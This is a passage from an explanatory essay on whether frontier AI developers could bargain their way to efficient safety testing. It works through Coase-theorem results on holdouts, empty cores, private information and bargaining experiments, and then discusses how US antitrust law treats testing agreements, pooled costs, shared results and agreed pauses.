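Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, replied that bargaining needn't stop once some parties have stayed out. Suppose four companies have 10 units of money each, and each unit contributed to a common project returns 0.4 units to every company. If all contribute everything, each ends with 16. If one keeps its money while the others contribute, it ends with 22 and they have 12 each. Their total is then 58, 6 less than if all had contributed, so they can all gain by reopening the talks. If they agree to contribute everything and split the extra 6 equally,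 the holdout ends with 23.5 and the others with 13.5 each.

Everyone contributes in the end, but the holdout does much better than the 16 it would have had by joining at once, so each company still has a reason to hold out. Okada shows that when talks are very unlikely to be cut off, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins immediately and shares the gains fairly. Under further conditions, everyone eventually joins in every equilibrium of a certain kind. That result is more encouraging for a permanent standards body, which can admit members year after year, than for an agreement to test one model, which can't be negotiated after the model's release.

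### Nothing starts unless everyone joins

The five developers could stop anyone from leaving by agreeing that the programme will not start until all of them have signed. No developer can then do better by refusing. If the other four have signed, the fifth gets 3 by signing and nothing by refusing. If one of the others hasn't signed, the fifth loses nothing by signing, because the programme won't run and there will be nothing to pay for.

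The rule works only if the developers believe it will be enforced. If the fifth refuses, the other four get nothing by cancelling the programme and 2.25 each by ignoring their own rule and going ahead. A fifth developer that expects them to go ahead will refuse and take its 6. The four could meet again to press it to sign, but its signature would be worth only an extra 0.75 to each of them. If another round of talks would cost each of them more than that in delay and legal fees, they are better off going ahead without it. Dixit and Olson found that the efficient equilibrium in their own model did not survive even very small transaction costs.

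People are sometimes more stubborn than this reasoning implies. Okada cites a 2009 experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, in which groups of four could set up an institution to fund a common good. The subjects were reluctant to set one up if anyone stayed out, and about 75% of the institutions that succeeded included all four. Similarly, a board that resents paying for a rival's safety might cancel a programme, even at a loss.

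Under the rule, the last developer to sign could also demand most of the 12 that the other four stand to gain. One company could block the programme for unrelated reasons, such as a new chief executive or advice from its lawyers. If each developer is 90% likely to sign, there is a 59% chance that all five will sign, and only a 35% chance that all ten members of a larger group will. SAFA's planners have not adopted the rule, since they expect to begin without Meta.

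An outside authority could make staying out of negotiations less attractive, and Dixit and Olson outlined a form of coercion that restores efficiency. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen found that two parties always reach an efficient outcome in their model, but larger groups tend to provide too little of a common good when members can abstain. They also found that free-riding can be avoided if parties do not own all their actions. For example, if a developer needed its rivals' consent to release a model, it could not escape their demands for testing by staying out of the negotiations. With more than two developers, the starting entitlement can therefore affect whether they test at all, contrary to the invariance claim.

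### What a partial agreement leaves out

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) is more pessimistic about bargaining among many firms, though it studies automation, not safety testing. In its model, a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings on wages. The dismissed workers then spend less, which reduces sales at every firm. With N firms, each loses only 1/N of the sales its layoffs destroy, so they all automate more than is good for their joint profits.

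If M of the firms form a coalition and maximise their combined profit, they take M/N of the damage into account. Their rate of automation still exceeds the best rate for all the firms by

ℓ(1 − M/N)/k,

where ℓ is the spending lost for each task that a firm automates and k measures how quickly further automation becomes harder. With five firms and no coalition, the excess is 0.8ℓ/k. In a coalition of three it falls to 0.4ℓ/k for the members, while the two outsiders carry on as before. It disappears only if all five join. A similar calculation applies to testing. Three developers that negotiate the amount of testing will count the benefit to each other but not the benefit to the other two, so they will probably test more than they would alone but less than would suit all five.

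Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons the full coalition won't form. Each firm gains by breaking the agreement, whatever the others do. The harm from any one firm is spread too thinly over the rest for anyone to negotiate about it. Rivals can't observe how much a firm automates, so they can't write a contract about it. Firms can't easily reverse automation, so later punishment doesn't undo the harm. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would fully correct the problem.

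The first reason doesn't hold under Coase's assumptions, because a contract with a large enough penalty makes breaking it unprofitable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that even costless negotiation would fail, but their argument depends on firms being unable to bind themselves. The second reason is weaker for frontier AI than for the whole economy, since a serious accident at one of four or five leading developers could hurt the others badly enough to make negotiating worthwhile. Their last two reasons apply better. Rivals can see when a developer releases a model but can't easily see how carefully the developer tested it, and a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them.

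### When two can always outbid three

Even if every party signs an agreement, some may find that they could do better without the others. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example in which this is true of every possible agreement. Coase repeated their figures in his reply, *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*.

Two factories, A and B, pollute a laundry, C. Working independently, A earns $3,000, B $8,000 and C $24,000. Any two can earn more by cooperating: A and B together earn $15,000, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. The best outcome for all three is for A and B to close and for C to earn $40,000 and use some of it to compensate them. The law lets A and B pollute, so C can't order them to stop.

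Suppose they agree on that and divide the $40,000 as in the first row below. The other rows show what happens if pairs break away in turn and split their extra earnings equally.

| Who has an agreement | A earns | B earns | C earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $4,750 | $9,750 | $25,500 | $40,000 |
| B and C | $3,000 | $10,125 | $25,875 | $39,000 |
| A and C | $4,062.50 | $8,000 | $26,937.50 | $39,000 |
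| A and B | $5,531.25 | $9,468.75 | $24,000 | $39,000 |

B and C do better by leaving A out. A then makes C a better offer, B makes A a better offer, and the offers can continue indefinitely. No division of the $40,000 prevents this. To keep every pair from leaving, A and B must receive at least $15,000 between them, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These minimums total $82,000 and count each firm twice, so the three firms would need at least $41,000. Economists say that the core, the set of divisions that no group can improve on by itself, is empty.

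If the law instead let the laundry shut the factories down, it would do so and earn $40,000, and nobody could offer it a better deal. The best outcome is therefore stable under this law but unstable under the other. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the theorem "cannot be proved if the core of the game is empty" (quoted in Vind, 1992, *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*).

Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He calculated that if the firms kept switching partners as in the table, they would average about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333, which is less for each firm than under the original three-way deal. Because the firms could foresee this, he argued, they would write penalties into the contract. A and B might each owe C $10,000 if they reopened the deal, and C might owe $20,000 to whichever firm it abandoned. He also saw little use in studying a world without transaction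 costs in detail.

His answer assumes that the firms settle on one contract before any pair makes a rival one. Ellingsen and Paltseva object to the original argument on other grounds. They point out that an empty core means the theory makes no prediction, not that it predicts bargaining will fail.

*Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* (2009) found that in laboratory bargaining games, inefficient agreements and rounds of switching partners were significantly more common when the core was empty, especially when property rights were poorly defined. Developers could face similar problems, because their legal rights against each other after an accident are unsettled.

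An empty core seems unlikely, though, if developers only want to share the cost of building tests. In the earlier example of pooling, any two developers saved $10 million by using a common set of tests, and all three saved $20 million. If the three split the $20 million equally, any two have about $13.3 million between them, which is more than the $10 million they could save without the third. The core would be empty only if the three-way saving fell below $15 million, for instance because negotiating with the third company and protecting secrets from it cost more than $5 million. Deals that affect competition are more worrying, because two developers could write a testing standard that suited their own models and slowed down the third's. The third would then have a strong reason to offer one of them a better deal.

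### The people who aren't there

A bargain that is efficient for the developers can still be bad for everyone else. Suppose A's test costs 12, saves A 5 and benefits B by 4. The companies would spend 12 to gain 9, so skipping the test is in their joint interest. But if the test would also save the public 20, for example by preventing fraud or damage to hospital computers, skipping it loses 17 overall.

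If the public could join the bargaining, the deal would be easy. A and B are only 3 short, and the public would gain far more than 3 by paying the difference. But if the 20 is spread over 300 million people, each stands to gain less than 7 cents. Nobody would hire a negotiator for that, and anyone who did would be paying for everyone else's protection.

A government can act for them, as the city council did for the neighbours of the feedlot in Santa Maria. It could pay A the missing 3, order the test, or make A liable for the public's losses. If A expected to pay the full 20 after skipping the test, running it would save A 25 and cost 12, so A would run it voluntarily. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told the Associated Press that governments could do more to hold AI companies responsible for the risks of their technology. She also suggested regulating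 their access to the electricity and water that data centres use.

Developers' interests overlap most with the public's in preventing conspicuous accidents. A disaster that everyone traced to one company's model could frighten customers away from every developer and bring strict regulation. Slower or less visible harms, such as a model giving slightly worse advice to some of its users, would hurt the industry much less. If developers chose the tests by bargaining among themselves, they would probably choose mostly tests that prevent conspicuous accidents.

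Governments also represent their own citizens, and many people who would suffer from an American model's failure live elsewhere. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accused the leading American companies of forming a cartel, raised this in objecting to Amodei's plan. He wrote that it would leave a handful of powerful companies, all in one country, to agree on shared standards and on how fast the technology should advance, which could concentrate power further. He also opposed Amodei's idea that the government should exempt these companies from competition law, arguing that the rules for such an important technology can't be "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

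Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has a commercial reason to resist their rules. But his worry also follows from the theory, because a bargain reflects only the interests of those who take part. Suppose a standard requires every developer to run tests that cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million. The large companies might therefore agree to a standard that did little for safety, to keep small rivals out.

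Amodei's plan partly addresses his objection, since it gives the US government and those of other democracies a role in coordinating the companies. SAFA doesn't, because its planners meant it to start without government oversight. Altman said that OpenAI welcomed federal safety standards but didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Doing without the exemption would address one of Gomez's complaints, but the same few companies would still be writing the rules.

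Another reply is that a wider group might never agree. Wachter was not defending the companies, but she called the cooperation between companies and governments that a slowdown would need "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Shared testing would need less cooperation, and the leading companies could begin it while others argued over a treaty. Such a start would be hard to trust unless the companies settled their commitments and published them. Until they do, said Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, independent auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

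Gomez's objection is much stronger against some forms of cooperation than others. Cohere loses nothing, and may save money, if the leaders share tests that anyone can use. But if they set conditions that a model must meet before customers or governments will accept it, Cohere has to follow rules its competitors wrote. SAFA's plans include both outside testing and certifying auditors, so the companies it leaves out have good reason to ask for a say in its standards before it starts work.

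## Can developers bargain when they do not know each other's payoffs?

In the earlier invented example, developers A and B settled on a price of $8.5 million for A's test because B knew that the test would cost A a net $7 million, and A knew that it was worth $10 million to B. Real developers don't publish such figures and can only guess at some of their own. Medema concluded that the efficiency claim needs perfect information, so we can't assume that real developers would bargain their way to an efficient outcome. How serious this problem is depends on what the companies don't know.

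A may know what a delay would cost it and not tell B. A and B may look at the same evidence and disagree about how dangerous A's model is. Or both may admit that they don't know. Of the three, this shared ignorance interferes least with bargaining.

### When nobody knows the risk

Suppose safety is B's only benefit from the test. An accident with A's model would cost B 100, and both companies guess that the test would cut the chance of one by 10 percentage points, so the test is worth 10 to B on average. If B pays A 8.5 to run it, nine times out of ten the test will prevent nothing. B may then regret paying, but both companies expected to gain when they signed.

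This can work even if the two developers don't know the true risk, as long as they use similar odds and care mainly about average outcomes. If an accident could bankrupt B, B would pay more than 10 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 100, which makes a deal even easier.

### When a company hides its costs

Now suppose that B knows its own benefit is 10 but has no idea what the test would cost A. As far as B can tell, A's net cost could be anything from 0 to 20, with every value equally likely. B makes a single offer of x, which A accepts if its cost is lower. The chance of that is x/20, so B gains on average

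(10 − x) × x/20.

B's average gain is largest when it offers 5. A's true cost is 7, so A refuses, and the surplus of 3 is lost. Offering 5 was still B's best choice given what it knew. A would accept an offer of 8.5 more often, but B would gain only 1.5 each time A accepted, for an average gain of 0.64 instead of 1.25.

Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, makes the same point using an apple-grower and a neighbour whose bees pollinate his trees. If he doesn't know what it costs her to keep more bees, he will offer less than the extra bees are worth to him, and sometimes her cost will be higher than his offer but lower than their worth to him.

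A could tell B that its cost is 7. But A would like B to believe that the cost is 9, whatever it really is, so B has little reason to trust the figure. A could prove it by opening its books, but they would also show when A plans to release the model and how much it expects to sell, which would be useful to B.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that two parties who don't know each other's payoffs will reach every deal that would benefit both. This includes procedures with several rounds of offers, sealed bids or a mediator.

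To cover every possible procedure, they used an argument called the revelation principle, which involves a hypothetical go-between whom both companies trust. Each company tells the go-between a figure in confidence, and the go-between decides whether the test runs and what B pays. The go-between can do any bluffing the companies would have done in another procedure, so they get the same result by telling it the truth. If no scheme with an honest go-between works, then no procedure works.

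In the standard case, A's net cost c and B's benefit b are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The test is worth running when b is greater than c, which happens half the time. The go-between could make both companies honest by paying A the benefit that B reports and charging B only the cost that A reports. A's report then affects whether the test runs but not how much A receives if it does, and A wants the test to run exactly when b exceeds its true cost. B has an incentive to be honest for the same reason.

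The go-between pays out b and takes in c, so it loses b − c on every test. Its average loss is 1/6, counting cases where no test runs. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that an outsider must contribute at least this much on average if every worthwhile test is to run and neither company is to expect a loss from taking part. Without an outsider's money, the companies have to give up some worthwhile tests.

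They do best under a scheme that runs the test only when b exceeds c by at least 1/4. A square with c along one side and b along the other shows how many worthwhile tests they lose. The worthwhile tests fill a triangle that is half the square. Those that still run fill a smaller triangle with two sides of 3/4, so its area is ½ × (3/4)², or 9/32.

| | If every worthwhile test ran | Under the best workable scheme |
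|---|---|---|
| Test runs when | b is greater than c | b is at least c + 1/4 |
| Share of all cases | 50% | 28% |
| Average gain | 1/6 (about 0.167) | 9/64 (about 0.141) |
| Share of the possible gain | 100% | 84% |

Nearly half of the worthwhile tests don't happen, but these are the tests that would have benefited the developers least, so they lose only 16% of the total gain. People concerned with the developers' profits will find this tolerable, but those concerned with how many models get tested may not.

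A simple procedure studied earlier by the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson reaches this limit. Each side writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, A asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 1/4, and B offers two-thirds of its benefit plus 1/12. If the range is 0 to 20 instead, the added amounts become 5 and 5/3. A, with its cost of 7, then asks for about 9.7, and B, with its benefit of 10, offers about 8.3, so they make no deal. If B's benefit were 14, it would offer 11 and they would settle at about 10.3.

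### Ways around the theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that each company can still refuse once it knows its own figure. If the companies commit themselves earlier, the difficulty can disappear. With the range from 0 to 20, the go-between loses an average of about 3.3 per model. If each company pays the go-between half of that, about 1.7, before it knows what its next test will cost or be worth, each still expects to gain about 3.3 from the scheme, so both sign. An A that already knew its cost was 16 would expect to gain only 0.4 and would refuse to pay. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had designed a scheme of this general kind that needs no outside money.

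Developers would therefore do better to sign a standing agreement covering the models of the next few years than to negotiate over each model as it nears release. By that point, each company knows how much a delay would hurt it, and those that would be hurt most will want to leave. A permanent body such as SAFA has an advantage here, provided that its members can't leave whenever a test becomes inconvenient.

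A government could also pay the 3.3. The extra tests would add only about 0.5 to the two companies' combined gain, so the rest of the subsidy would simply make them richer. The payment makes sense if those tests also protect the public, or if the government has other reasons to want more models tested.

The companies may not need help if they roughly know each other's figures. The theorem applies when the possible costs and benefits overlap, so that nobody can be sure the test is worthwhile. If everyone knows that the test costs A at most 8 and is worth at least 9 to B, they can fix the price at 8.5 without learning the exact numbers. The theorem also requires that the figures can fall anywhere in their ranges. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 works there because the only worthwhile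 trade is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and both accept it.

For frontier models, overlap seems likely. Some tests are obviously worth running, such as checking whether a model gives out instructions for making a biological weapon, and developers could easily set a price for those. Negotiations would be harder over an extra month of testing that might not be worth the delay.

Two other assumptions fit developers less well. Myerson and Satterthwaite treated the two figures as independent, but both a developer's savings from a test and its rival's benefit depend on how dangerous the model is. They also assumed that the buyer knows what it is buying. A knows things about its model that B does not, some of which would change B's view of its own benefit, so B has more reason to be suspicious than in the standard case.

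### The starting right matters again

Private information also undermines the invariance claim that the companies will do the same testing whoever holds the right. In the standard case, if A has the right to release its model untested, the best workable scheme leads to a test 28% of the time. If B instead has the right to insist on the test, A must pay B for permission to skip it, and they reach a deal only when A's cost exceeds B's benefit by at least 1/4. That also happens 28% of the time, so the test runs in the other 72% of cases. Under either law, testing is efficient in 50% of cases.

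*Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (2002) extends this to things that people can have more or less of, such as days of testing. For a broad class of preferences, even the most efficient outcome the parties can reach stays too close to what would have happened without a deal. Whoever holds the right at the start therefore has an advantage in the bargaining. American law mostly lets a developer release what it likes without its rivals' consent, so we should expect private bargains to produce too little testing, even by the developers' own standards.

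### Is Coase refuted?

Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, observed that some economists take the theorem as a guide to how much a government should do, while others regard it as the tautology that people who negotiate efficiently get efficient results. Farrell thought the theorem important only if we believe that efficient negotiation is likely. We can always keep the theorem by blaming a failure on "bargaining imperfection", but that may not be useful.

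According to Maskin, Farrell argued that private information is a counterexample to the Coase theorem and a reason for the government to act. The government could impose a scheme like that of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, though the scheme might leave one party worse off than with no agreement.

Maskin accepts the example but blames the inefficiency on monopoly power. The apple-grower can push down the price because he is the only buyer of the bees' services, and he could do the same if he were buying honey. With many beekeepers and many growers, nobody can gain much by hiding their value or cost, and a market price leads to a nearly efficient result. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites several papers that found that trade in ordinary goods approaches efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

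This reply doesn't help A and B much. Only A can agree to hold back A's model, so A is the sole seller however many developers there are. Maskin also found that free-riding returns in large groups when nobody can be excluded from the benefit, as when bees pollinate every orchard.

For that case Maskin suggests a law that officials could apply without knowing what pollination is worth. Those who sign the contract agree on a fee and draw lots, so that about three-quarters of them pay it. Everyone who hasn't signed must pay the same fee, so signing is cheaper on average. A government could likewise charge developers outside a testing agreement the fee its members set. It would have to keep members from setting a high fee to punish outsiders, a temptation that Maskin notes.

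### What people do with hidden payoffs

Most of Hoffman and Spitzer's pairs chose the efficient number even when each student saw only one column of payoffs, but the students could freely discuss what they saw. In *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, McKelvey and Page (2000) had people bargain in pairs, some knowing both sides' payoffs and others only their own. Subjects could make offers in any order but could not send each other messages. With private information, the outcomes were significantly less efficient and more biased. Bargaining often broke down, which shouldn't happen if the Coase theorem holds. McKelvey and Page rejected the Coase theorem for bargaining with private information in favour of a generalised version of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which predicts some breakdowns and a bias towards the outcome without a deal.

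A might run the test without being paid, a possibility that neither experiment includes. *Contracting under asymmetric information and externalities* (Nieken and Schmitz, 2023) studied this with 320 students in Karlsruhe. Player A could carry out a project that benefited player B. A gained 6 points from the project half the time and lost 10 the other half, and only A knew which. B gained 14 points in some pairs and 24 in others, so everyone knew that the project was always worth doing.

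Oddly, the larger benefit makes the problem easier to solve. When B's benefit is 14, paying A 10 leaves B with 4 for certain. Paying nothing gives B the full 14 whenever A would have gone ahead anyway, or 7 on average, so B should keep the money. When the benefit is 24, paying leaves B with 14 and not paying gives an average of 12, so B should pay. In general, if A's loss is L and the chance that A would go ahead unpaid is p, B's benefit must be at least

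L/(1 − p),

which is 20 here. Below that level, no form of bargaining can make the project go ahead every time.

Some pairs could exchange only a single offer from B, while others had three minutes to chat and make binding offers. When the project suited A, it went ahead at least 94% of the time in every version. When it didn't, the results were as follows:

| How they bargained | B's benefit | Theory | Projects that went ahead |
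|---|---|---|---|
| Single offer | 14 | None | 9% |
| Single offer | 24 | All | 51% |
| Free chat | 14 | At most half | 56% |
| Free chat | 24 | Possibly all | 69% |

When the benefit was small, deals failed about as often as the theory predicts, but when it was large, they failed surprisingly often. Resentment was part of the reason. An offer of 11 left A with 1 point and B with 13, and A turned it down 38% of the time. Nobody turned down an offer of 12 or more. Other deals failed because B offered too little, but the students improved with practice. In the last four of the eight rounds, agreement rates with the large benefit rose to 61% with a single offer and 81% with chat.

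Talking helped even though A had an obvious motive to lie about the project. Pairs were more likely to agree when A said outright that the project would bring a loss and mentioned honesty or trust, and less likely to agree when A brought up fairness. A developer's safety team might talk this honestly with a rival's, but the people who set the price probably would not.

To apply the formula to the running example, suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A will run the test anyway. Paying A 7 then raises B's expected benefit by only 5, half of the 10 the test is worth to B, so B won't pay. B would pay only if the test were worth at least 14 to it. A company with a reputation for careful testing will therefore find it hard to get its rivals to contribute. Amodei's unconditional promise to let evaluators into Anthropic, for example, left rivals no reason to pay for that access. A developer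 that plans to test may also be tempted to hint that it won't, so that its rivals will pay.

The result is more encouraging for the most valuable tests. If a test's average value to B is several times what it costs A, B should pay for it even if B suspects that A might have run it without payment.

Information problems have also blocked bargains outside the laboratory. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Jens Abildtrup and colleagues of negotiations between Danish waterworks and farmers over pollution, in which the Coase theorem failed. Abildtrup and colleagues blamed transaction costs, behaviour that didn't maximise profit, and imperfect information.

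### Learning the figures by trading

Developers will deal with each other many times, so they might learn from experience what testing is worth. Scheid and colleagues asked whether two firms could reach Coase's outcome when neither knows even its own payoffs at the start. In each round, the upstream firm picks an action that also affects the downstream firm, such as how much to produce. Each firm then sees its own payoff, with some random noise, and learns from it.

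Without payments, the upstream firm learns what is best for itself and ignores the harm, so the combined loss keeps growing for as long as the two go on. With payments, the downstream firm can follow a procedure that Scheid and colleagues call BELGIC:

1. It picks one of the upstream firm's possible actions and offers the same payment for it over many rounds.
2. It counts how often the upstream firm takes the offer. If the answer is rarely, it raises the payment, and if nearly always, it lowers it, halving the range of possible prices each time.
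3. Once it has a price for every action, it tries out combinations of its own actions and the ones it can buy, and settles on whatever leaves it best off after paying.

Scheid and colleagues proved that the average loss per round, compared with the best joint outcome, shrinks towards zero. In a simulation with ten possible levels of output, level 5 was best for the upstream firm alone and level 8 was best for the two firms combined. With BELGIC, the firms converged on level 8.

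But learning is slow. The simulation ran for five million rounds. For a standard learning method, the guaranteed upper limit on the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). The limit on the average loss therefore falls roughly as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. A developer makes a few major releases a year, and its models and rivals change between them, whereas the payoffs in the simulation stayed the same. Serious accidents are also probably too rare for developers to estimate the risk by counting them.

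The procedure also depends on the upstream firm responding honestly to each offer. Once the firm learns that a payment is worth more to it than the alternatives, it accepts. A shrewder firm would refuse good offers for a while to make its rival think it required a higher payment. Scheid and colleagues therefore address ignorance that both firms share, but not the hidden costs that Myerson and Satterthwaite study. The procedure might suit things developers could trade every day, such as reports of new jailbreaks, better than the testing of a whole model.

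### When the companies disagree about the risk

A's net cost is still 7, and B would still lose 100 in an accident with A's model. If B thinks the test would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, it will pay up to 10, so a deal is possible. If B thinks the cut would be only 5 points, it will pay at most 5, which doesn't cover A's cost. Even though both companies know all the costs and neither is hiding anything, whether the test runs depends on B's estimate of a risk reduction that nobody can measure.

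The bargain also depends on A's own estimate of how much the test would reduce the risk of an accident. A's net cost of 7 is a cost of 12 minus an expected saving of 5. If an accident would cost A 50, that saving means A also expects the test to cut the risk by 10 percentage points. If A is more confident in its model and expects a cut of only 2 points, its expected saving falls to 1 and its net cost rises to 11, which is more than even a worried B will pay.

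AI industry leaders disagreed publicly in 2026 about how much caution the technology needs. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, while Zuckerberg and Huang objected to the White House's planned regulator.

These positions are poor evidence of what anyone would pay for a test. A chief executive who thinks the danger is small can make the same objection as one who fears that a regulator will favour competitors. A company that is ahead may call for a slowdown because it is frightened or because it wants to keep its lead. Rivals therefore struggle to tell sincere disagreement about risk from hidden motives. Sincere disagreement may also persist however much evidence the parties share, as it did among the students who read the same accident testimony and predicted different awards.

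In principle, companies that disagree about how much a test would cut the risk can bet on its result. Take the case where A thinks the test would cut the risk by 10 points and B thinks 5. Suppose the test cuts the risk by finding a fault that would otherwise have caused an accident. B could promise to pay A 80 if the test finds such a fault and nothing if it doesn't. Both would sign, and the test would run, because A expects to receive 8 on average, which is more than its cost of 7, and B expects to pay 4, which is less than its benefit of 5.

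If A is more confident than B, and puts the chance that the test finds a fault at 2% while B puts it at 10%, the bet is reversed. B pays A 12 in advance, and A returns 25 if the test finds a fault. A expects to keep 11.5, which covers its net cost of 11. B expects to pay 9.5 for a test it values at 10.

Because A runs the test, it can misreport the result. Under the first contract, A can earn 80 by inventing a fault. Under the second, it can save 25 by hiding a real one, which is much worse because the model might then go on sale with the fault. Contracts like these need someone else to run the test or check the result.

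### Why test results are hard to sell

Even without a bet, the results are awkward to trade. Suppose A discovers a trick that makes its model help with hacking and that may also work on B's model. B can't judge what the discovery is worth until it knows what the trick is, and by then it no longer needs to pay. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem with selling information.

A could describe the finding vaguely and ask B to trust it, but then B has to worry about which findings A is willing to sell. Suppose a finding is worth anything from 0 to 10 to B, with all values equally likely, and revealing it costs A 60% of that in embarrassment and lost advantage. Every finding is worth more to B than it costs A, so a sale could always benefit both. But if B offers 3, A will sell only findings worth 5 or less to B, which are worth 2.5 on average. If B offers 6, A will sell everything,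 but the average is only 5. At any price, B pays more than it gets on average, so it buys nothing. George Akerlof explained in 1970 how sellers who know more than buyers can ruin the market for used cars in this way.

Here too the companies would do better to agree before either knows what it will find. If each promises to share all its findings, each expects to receive 5 and give up 3 for every finding exchanged, a net gain of 2. The promise is hardest to keep when a finding is serious, because revealing it then harms the company most. A rival might also never notice that a company had withheld a finding.

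Test results from an unreleased model can reveal its abilities as well as its faults. If A reports that its new model broke into a test network that no earlier model could, B can respond by releasing its own model sooner, cutting its prices or assigning more researchers to hacking. If A has always reported such results and suddenly stops, B may learn nearly as much from the missing report.

Bargaining can itself reveal private information. If A demands a high price for a month's delay, that suggests it expects to sell a lot in that month. If A refuses any price, B may conclude that a release is very near. A careful company might therefore decline to discuss testing a particular model at all, even when both sides would gain from a deal.

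An outside tester could reduce these leaks by telling B only whether A's model had passed, or by reporting a fault without saying whose model had it. But with three or four leading developers, B could often guess whose it was. Confidentiality also doesn't remove the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found, because they had already assumed a go-between that keeps every secret. In their standard case, two companies can expect at most 84% of the possible gain with perfect confidentiality, and companies that have to protect their secrets from each other will probably get less.

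## Would competition law allow the agreement?

Unlike Coase's rancher and farmer, competing companies may not sign every contract that suits them. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids some agreements between rivals because the rivals gain at their customers' expense. For example, two ranchers might agree to keep fewer steers so that buyers have to pay more for meat. Hoffman and Spitzer's list of conditions excludes this case by assuming that no seller can affect the price, but three or four leading AI developers acting together might well be able to. An agreement that made their models safer could therefore land them in court if it also delayed the models or made them more expensive.

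### Two ways to judge a deal between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts apply it in two ways. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal *per se*, or in themselves. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the companies' reasons for making it don't matter. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

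Courts normally treat agreements among rivals to limit output the same way they treat price fixing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in a 1984 case about televised college football that such agreements are very likely to harm competition. The Court still applied the rule of reason to the football rules, because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some things, but it struck the rules down.

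Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety in the developers' favour. In the 1970s an association of engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. Developers could also argue that shared tests give customers a better product, which is an argument about competition. An agreed slowdown is harder to defend this way, because its purpose is to reduce competition.

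Losing an antitrust case would be expensive. A private plaintiff can collect three times its loss, customers can sue as a class, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials don't. In the earlier example, A's test produced a surplus of $3 million for A and B together. Suppose they expect to spend $2 million on lawyers and see a 5% chance of losing a case over $10 million in harm to customers. The award would be $30 million, so a 5% chance of paying it adds $1.5 million to their expected legal costs, for a total of $3.5 million. That is more than the surplus, so they drop the deal even though they are 95% confident that it is legal.

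### A bargain is an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer doesn't break it by deciding on its own to test for an extra month, or by making a public promise without asking for anything in return, as Amodei did when he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators.

In a Coasean bargain, by contrast, each side acts because the other does. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If a rival had accepted this unilateral statement as an offer, the two would have had an agreement to hold back their products. Felstead finds the same problem in OpenAI's charter, where the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the project's consent to assist it, and a court might see the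 result as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

Felstead's longer analysis from 2025 groups the legal dangers of cooperation into limits on output, price fixing, dividing up the market and exchanging commercially sensitive information. The terms of a testing agreement raise these dangers to very different degrees:

| Term | Main danger | Likely standard | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Tests that favour their authors' models | Rule of reason | Low |
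| Pooled cost of building tests | Companies stop trying to outdo each other on safety | Rule of reason | Low |
| Exchanged results | Rivals learn about unreleased products | Rule of reason | Low for released models, moderate for unreleased ones |
| Promise not to release a model until it passes | A limit on output | Uncertain | Considerable |
| Agreed delay or pause | A limit on output | Possibly illegal in itself | High |

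These are rough judgements, and Felstead stresses that everything depends on the precise details of the agreement.

Shared tests carry little antitrust risk as long as companies are free to ignore them. The risk grows when customers or regulators treat passing the tests as a condition of sale. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring filled a fire-safety association's meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic pipe, and the Supreme Court let a maker of plastic pipe sue. If a few AI developers wrote tests that everyone else had to pass, their smaller competitors could bring a similar case.

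Sharing the cost of safety research has led to antitrust action before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls, partly by agreeing that none would install a device before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. Developers who pool their testing should therefore leave each company free to test more than the rest, and to advertise that it does.

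Exchanging test results carries more legal risk when a model is unreleased, because a rival could learn from the results what is coming and when. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 exchange to public models because they feared regulators, though a wish to keep secrets would explain the limit equally well. An outside tester who reports only faults and passes would reduce both the legal and the commercial risk.

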